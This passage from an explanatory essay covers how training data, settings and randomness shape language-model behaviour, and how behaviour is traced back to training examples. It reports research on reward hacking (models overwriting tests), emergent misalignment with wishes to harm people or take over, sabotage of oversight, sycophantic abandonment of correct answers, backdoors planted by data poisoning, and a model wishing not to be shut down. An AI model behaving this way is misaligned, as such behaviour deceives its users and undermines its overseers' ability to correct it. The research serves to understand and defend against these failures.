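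Bensmail then simulated the common research practice of averaging explanations over a range of regularisation strengths and reporting the top 50 genes. The reported list typically shared 41 genes with the most similar single model. Where the researcher had centred the range affected which model was most similar (rank correlation 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range.

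Strong regularisation was slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, so a researcher who always chose the most accurate model would have favoured its genes. But an accuracy gain of a fifth of a percentage point is little reason to believe one list over the other. In a separate test, Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow and refitted it to 20 resamples of its patients. Even the refit closest to the averaged list contained only 23 of its 50 genes, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits.

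These figures don't carry over to language models, which are very different from logistic regression. But the experiment shows that a search range can determine an explanation even when no randomness is involved, and that someone who sees only the final list of genes can't tell that it did.

### When the cause changes from run to run

Suppose a developer removes a dataset, retrains the model and finds that it flatters people less. Part of the change may be luck:

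observed change = effect of removing the dataset + luck in the second run − luck in the first run

Chance differences between training runs can affect a model's behaviour as much as the choice of training text does. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 percentage points from the average for its text collection. Comparing two collections using one model from each therefore gives a typical error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, while the collections' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Three pre-training runs per collection would reduce the error to about 2.8 points.

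Randomness also affects training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped the first two examples of the digit 1. One got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second, although the dataset was the same.

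Averaging the scores over many runs doesn't fully determine which examples matter. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one item always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who will retrain only once should remove the first item, but one who will train many models and keep the best has more to gain from removing the second.

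*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a training example's influence as how much removing it changes the distribution of results over possible training runs. An example can have a large influence by widening the spread of results, even if it barely changes the average. Saying that a document caused a behaviour then means that it made the behaviour more likely among the models the recipe could have produced. The behaviour might still appear in a run without that document, or be absent from a run with it.

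### Are averages stable enough?

On broad test scores, differences between training runs are often small and average out. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that the true error rates of fully trained networks vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers ran the last 10% of a model's training three times on different data and got average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. The second result is weaker evidence because the three runs shared the early part of training, when small changes have the largest effects.

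The direction of a large effect can also be stable. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case they tested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for a narrow fine-tune that makes a model misbehave broadly, and found no run that behaved clearly better while fitting the data equally well.

Smaller effects on particular abilities are less dependable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on artificial symbol sequences in models with 3 billion weights, using three seeds. The stage raised the average score on general tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that the stage either harmed or helped grammar.

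The average score of models trained with the same recipe sometimes describes none of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, reset its last layers in 80 random ways, and trained each version on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. An average would fall between the two groups. The low-scoring group disappeared when the model had 1.5 billion weights.

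Even when an average is meaningful, estimating it can take many runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests for its code. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs and recorded the point at which at least half of a model's responses were hacks. For each of eight recipes with ten runs, they used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The typical error was 23.5%, and the two rankings of the recipes had a correlation of only 0.67. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model did better, with an error of 11.3% and a correlation of 0.85.

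Repeating all of training usually takes too much computing to be practical. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pre-trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. Researchers often skip repeats even in fine-tuning experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data without repeating them across seeds, because that would have taken far more computing. Repeating post-training takes less computing than repeating pre-training. But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, it barely changed which prompts a model failed on, so repeating only that stage would have missed most of the variation.

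## How can training change behaviour the data never mentions?

Someone who read all of a model's training data could still fail to predict its behaviour. Training adjusts one shared set of weights, so learning to imitate one kind of text, or to earn one kind of reward, can also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have produced such side effects in many experiments since 2025. OpenAI found one in its own products when ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

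### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase looked alarming at the time.

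Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff looked at where they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, called Nerdy, had a system prompt for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

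The system prompt explained part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine responses models had written during reinforcement learning. They compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

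OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet responses without the prompt also mentioned goblins. Staff tracked responses with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

Synthetic data can spread such a habit further. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward favours a word, the word becomes more common in the responses, then in the fine-tuning data, and then in the responses of the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

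OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to suppress these mentions with a prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the Codex instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

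OpenAI measured how often creature words appeared, which responses the reward favoured, and how the rate of mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt. It inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other responses. This is plausible, but both rates would also have risen if something else in training had encouraged mentions of creatures regardless of the prompt. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, and it doesn't estimate how much the reused responses contributed.

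The habit reached production in several successive models. OpenAI could investigate because it had kept the responses from reinforcement learning and could score them. An outsider with only the fine-tuning data might have noticed the references to goblins, but would not have found the reward that favoured them.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, used two copies of the same model. They gave the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any response that wasn't just numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student became more likely to name the owl as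 its favourite animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it. Each teacher wrote 30,000 responses, and the student trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the special prompt. In one test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Yet when the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from the control's, it did barely better than chance.

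The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. After training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, some Qwen students named their teacher's favoured animal less often than the control did.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher tends to move towards the teacher when it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ_T. Its outputs on any input then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs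 changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by the teacher's change shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

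A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference by training only on the teacher's numbers. The model's number output is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on that number. Since both weights affect the number equally, training raises them equally, to 0.5 each. The student now outputs the right number and has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were a different model, whose number output depended on a and a third weight c, training would change those two weights and leave b at 0.

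The theory covers one small step from weights that the teacher and student share, and it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the experiments only the teacher's system prompt is different. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. The team found that a system prompt about loving an animal has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that fine-tuning the student on numbers the teacher generated builds a similar vector into the student.

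When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The vector's effect on numbers is partly specific to each model, which would explain why other models learn less from the teacher's numbers.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They fine-tuned small Pythia models with 160 million weights to prefer a particular animal, then trained students on numbers these teachers generated. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

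| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. While preparing this comparison, Tang and colleagues found that some of the published PolyPythia models, which were supposed to have different initial weights, had not used different seeds for them, so the team had to train replacements.

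Traits pass between models more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens the teacher chose. In this set-up, which is becoming more common in post-training, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities. Filtering the text cannot remove the information in those probabilities. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the researchers had screened the text for words about bears.

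### The same data with different settings

Whether a student acquires the trait also depends on its training settings. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on to them. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

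The effect was also fragile. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the student with a different system prompt could easily have missed the change.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that LoRA is the cause. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect kept growing as the rank fell. When trained on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 add-on. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude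 more data than a rank-2 add-on to pass on the trait. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

These results make it hard to call any dataset safe or unsafe on its own. In the formula weights = A(D, w, h, r), D can stay the same while a change in h gives an ordinary student a strong preference for cats. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that regularisation favours simpler solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's numbers than learning their details one by one.

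Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in commercial models when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's paid interface. But they created the trait deliberately and trained the student models on data made for the purpose. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. None of these studies identifies a trait that reached a released product this way by accident.

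### Flattery from neutral preference data

The closest case to such an accident involves the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a released open model. Its post-training includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested how readily the model abandons a correct answer. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions it could answer, then challenged each answer with objections such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage left the rate about the same.

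Little in the preference data suggests this outcome. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 shows the model giving up a correct answer. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A reader of these examples would expect training on them to make the model less likely to flatter users.

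Blank and colleagues found the explanation in the source of the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected response. The developer, Ai2, used this method because a student can learn from the difference in quality. But the large model also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. For such pairs, the reward that best fits the labels is approximately

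reward(y) = ln( p_large(y) / p_small(y) )

where y is a response and each p is the probability that the model in question would write it. Training on this reward makes the student more like the large model wherever the two models differ, even if the difference is too faint to see in any one response.

Swapping the labels confirmed that the direction of the comparison matters. Students trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. The researchers also trained 15 students on responses from various pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two rates of giving in within each pair explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so much of the effect comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

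No small set of bad examples caused the flattery. Blank and colleagues tried a filtering method that had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% when its inventors discarded 30,000 examples, but discarding 60,000 did not reduce the flattery. Training on about 75,000 randomly selected pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could delete most of the dataset and still get the same behaviour.

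For this dataset, a record of which model wrote each response is more informative than the responses themselves, but such records are not always available. Blank and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. They could not calculate the expected effect of its official preference data because the developers had not specified which model wrote each response. Training on that data slightly reduced the rate at which the model gave in. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, the rate more than doubled.

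Other evidence suggests that preference training is often not the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three tests on open models and found that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had already established much of the behaviour. On most tests, preference training had little or no further effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

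These findings are compatible with the Olmo result if the effect depends on which models write the two responses, as the Tülu experiment suggests. The tests also measure different things, since a model can praise its users without abandoning correct answers. Blank and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and one kind of conversation, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism adds to flattery in large commercial models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved a more obvious pressure toward flattery, a reward based on users' ratings.

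### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

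In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models trained on the correct answers did not, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which a person checking the data would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

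Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the reward favoured wrong answers. This matters because text written by a model told to give bad advice might carry hidden traces of malice, as in subliminal learning, whereas a reward is only a number and leaves much less room for such traces.

### How common is emergent misalignment?

Later experiments found very different rates of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. They trained each version with two random seeds. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly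 more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. The effect also recurred in GPT-4o.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Whether the same data causes misalignment can therefore depend on when training stops.

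Low rates of misalignment are difficult to interpret. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. Their answers met the usual criteria for misalignment 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately harmful code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, rates also depend on the questions, the judge model and the thresholds, and models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

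The leading explanation is that the model learned to represent malicious characters during pre-training. Such a character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the character more active everywhere. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can try to interpret. One of its 2.1 million features was active in every misaligned model they examined, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

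Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the persona representation predates narrow fine-tuning, because it identified one in a model before any such training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that activations recorded before fine-tuning help predict how misaligned each answer will be afterwards. If this explanation is right, the misalignment is caused partly by the fine-tuning data and partly by pre-training data that a deployer usually cannot see.

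The experiments with GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, show that commercial models can become broadly misaligned when trained on deliberately bad answers. Results from more realistic training are milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Just 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

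### A few documents among millions

Sometimes the data does contain the behaviour, but in so few documents that nobody is likely to find them. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts such documents. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to implant a harmless behaviour: writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaving normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean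 data as the smallest.

For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the other documents were about as long, there would be about 155 million of them, and a person who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably miss the behaviour too, because they would not include the trigger.

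Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. They fine-tuned an open Llama model and, through OpenAI's interface, the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the models learned the implanted behaviour.

The researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on a production model. In one experiment, further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened the implanted behaviour, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. The models they pre-trained were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and more complicated behaviours might take more documents to implant.

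## How is behaviour traced back to training examples?

Training data attribution is about a training run that never happened. How would a model's behaviour change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again, with everything else the same? If B is the behaviour and z is the example,

effect of removing z = B(A(D without z, w, h, r)) − B(A(D, w, h, r))

B has to be a number. Researchers often use the loss on one response, which is low when the model gives that response a high probability. To study flattery, they could take a flattering answer and look for the training examples whose removal would make it less likely. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that z can also be a single token, a group of documents or a whole source.

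Retraining is the reference standard because it actually removes the examples being tested, but it takes far too much computation for large models. Pre-training a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours in the project mentioned earlier, so testing 1,000 documents one at a time would take 15 million GPU-hours. Repeating the runs to average out random variation would multiply that total.

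Even if retraining cost nothing, removing one document at a time would not always reveal what influenced the model. If two documents contain the same false claim, removing only one may change almost nothing. Most attribution methods try to estimate the effect of removal without retraining, but some define influence differently.

### The influence function

An influence function uses calculus on the trained model to estimate the effect of a training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

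Suppose training has reached a minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the average training loss. The gradient of that loss is then zero. If example z counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the minimum moves by a small step Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient must be zero again:

HΔ + ε g_train ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves in every direction. (In the earlier formula for a single training step, H described the test loss instead.) Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the test loss turns the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. Dividing by ε gives

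influence = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

The last factor, g_train, is the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. z can shift the weights a long way in directions where the training loss is flat, but barely shifts them where it curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The first factor, g_test, measures how much that shift affects the behaviour in question.

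If the influence is negative, giving z more weight lowers the test loss, which makes the tested response more likely. Each of the n training examples has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have a single weight, θ, and always predict θ. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)². Training sets θ to the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true effect of removing the 10 is to change θ by −2.

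The influence function can estimate this. The behaviour here is the prediction itself, so the first gradient is 1. At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6. The second derivative of the average loss is 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and removing the 10 should change the prediction by −¼ × 6 = −1.5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers. Removing the 10 leaves three of the four terms, which lowers the curvature from 1 to ¾. This makes the weight move further, by −1.5 / ¾ = −2, which is the true answer.

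In this model, the estimate always equals the true change multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so with a million examples the error would be one part in a million. The error can be much larger when a large group is removed. Removing both the 3 and the 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but their separate influence estimates add up to only −1.25.

A second error appears when the behaviour is a curved function of the weights. If the behaviour is the loss on a test value of 5, the influence function predicts that removing the 10 will raise the loss by 1.5. The loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5, partly because it gets steeper as the prediction moves away from 5.

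### Influence functions for large models

Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind this derivation. Training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and the Hessian often has no usable inverse. The Hessian is also very large, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the usual fixes. Researchers replace the Hessian with a similar matrix, G, which never has negative curvature, and add a small positive number λ to its diagonal (damping) so that an inverse always exists. The resulting formula, with (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹, describes how the weights would move if z counted slightly more while the model had to keep its weights and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. It no longer describes the effect of retraining from scratch.

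To make G manageable, a method called K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of G with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have 2 million entries in total, instead of a trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the approximation error.

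In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. Earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). The researchers still had to calculate a gradient for every training example they scored, so they first searched for passages that shared distinctive words with the response they were studying. This saves a great deal of computing, but the search might miss influential passages that use different wording.

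One response the researchers studied expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passages were about survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AI. When the researchers translated the response into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages still influenced it, and their influence was stronger in larger models.

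A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical response, but no passage had enough influence to suggest that the model was reciting it. Many responses therefore can't be traced to a single document.

Anthropic's study covered only pre-trained models. A released model has also been through post-training, so tracing its behaviour to pre-training data means working back through at least two stages. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, do this by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. Leaving out a constant factor, their formula is

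influence = −g_test · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · g_train

Read from right to left, the formula's terms give the effect of a pre-training example on the pre-trained weights, the effect of that change on the fine-tuned weights, and the effect of the fine-tuned weights on the behaviour. H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians for pre-training and fine-tuning, and α sets how strongly the formula ties the fine-tuned weights to the pre-trained ones. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a released model with 3 billion weights.

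### Compression, sampling and reversal

TRAK, published in 2023, makes the calculation cheaper by shrinking the gradients. It treats the trained model as if its output were a linear function of its weights, then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Such random projections approximately preserve the products between gradients, which are what the method needs. If φ is a shortened gradient and Φ is the table of all the shortened training gradients, the score of training example i is

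score = φ_test · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The first three factors play the same roles as in the influence function, but the matrix in the middle is now small enough to invert directly. The last factor uses pᵢ, the probability the model assigns to the right answer on example i, so an example the model already predicts with near certainty gets almost no credit.

In TRAK's largest language experiment, on a model with 300 million weights, the projection reduced each gradient to 4,000 numbers. TRAK also averages its scores over several trained models or checkpoints, because chance differences between training runs can overwhelm the scores from a single run. Deng and colleagues report that a related method, TrackStar, has been scaled to the pre-training of models with 8 billion weights.

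Another approach avoids the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained weights with an average over many plausible sets nearby. The influence of an example then depends on how its loss varies together with the test loss across those sets:

influence = −Cov(loss on z, test loss)

If the two losses rise and fall together, giving z more weight would lower the test loss. In the example with four numbers, the standard Bayesian calculation gives θ a variance of ¼ around the mean of 4. When the prediction rises, the loss on the 10 falls, and the covariance between them is −6 × ¼ = −1.5. The estimated effect of the 10 on the prediction is therefore 1.5, the same as before, but this calculation doesn't require inverting anything. Kreer and colleagues say the method is currently limited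 to models of about 3 billion weights and to 50 million training tokens, and that it is unclear how to choose its hyperparameters.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by training the model on its own response and measuring how its loss on each training text changes. This is reasonable because swapping g_test and g_train in the influence function gives the same result. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model for ten steps each, one to make the response more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training text under both copies and rank the texts by the difference.

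The method calculates the loss on each training text twice but needs no gradients for those texts, which saves computing. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books. It ranks texts by the size of the difference between the two losses and ignores the sign, so a text near the top may have made the response either more or less likely.

### Following the training run

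Influence functions look only at the finished model. A method from 2020 called TracIn adds up what happened during training. By the first term of the earlier formula for a single step, training on z with a learning rate of η lowers the test loss by about η (g_test · g_train). TracIn adds these amounts over the run. In practice, it uses only a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn score = Σ η (g_test · g_train), summed over checkpoints

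A positive score means that training on z tended to lower the test loss. The method is popular because it is simple and involves no Hessian. But it measures how much the model changed while training on z, and later training can undo that change.

Suppose the prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each of the four numbers in turn, in a single pass. If the 10 comes first, it moves the prediction from 0 to 5, and TracIn credits it with 5. Each of the next three steps halves what is left of that change, so only 0.625 remains at the end. If the 10 comes last, it moves the prediction from 2.125 to about 6.06. TracIn credits it with only 3.94, but all of that remains. TracIn therefore gives the 10 more credit when it comes first, even though its lasting effect is larger when it comes last.

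Trajectory methods correct this by following each change to the end of the run. For a model that trains on one example at a time, and uses z only at step t, the effect of removing z on the final weights is approximately

(I − η_T H_T) … (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) η_t g_train

where T is the last step. Each bracket describes how one later step shrinks, stretches or turns the change. In the example, every bracket equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The method needs no minimum and no inverse Hessian, and it takes account of the order of the data.

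Trajectory methods need a record of the whole run, including the weights, learning rate and examples at every step. A version called SOURCE needs less, because it divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each. It also averages over possible data orders, so it estimates the effect on a typical run rather than on the one that took place. Deng and colleagues note that TracIn and the trajectory methods assume a basic form of gradient descent, whereas developers normally train language models with more complex optimisers such as Adam.

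### Learning from many subsets

With enough computing, researchers can stay closer to real retraining. Datamodels, introduced in 2022, involve training many models on random subsets of the data and recording the behaviour of each. A linear regression then predicts the behaviour from which examples were in the subset:

predicted behaviour = β₀ + Σ βᵢ × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

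The coefficient βᵢ is the estimated influence of example i. The regression assumes that the effects of examples add up. It also favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, which reduces the number of models needed.

The Shapley value, described earlier for training changes, can also divide credit among training examples. Deng and colleagues describe it as the only method that meets four fairness conditions. The first three are that the shares add up to the total, an example that never changes anything gets nothing, and two interchangeable examples get equal shares. The fourth is that if two measures of performance are added together, each example's share of the combined measure equals the sum of its shares for the two.

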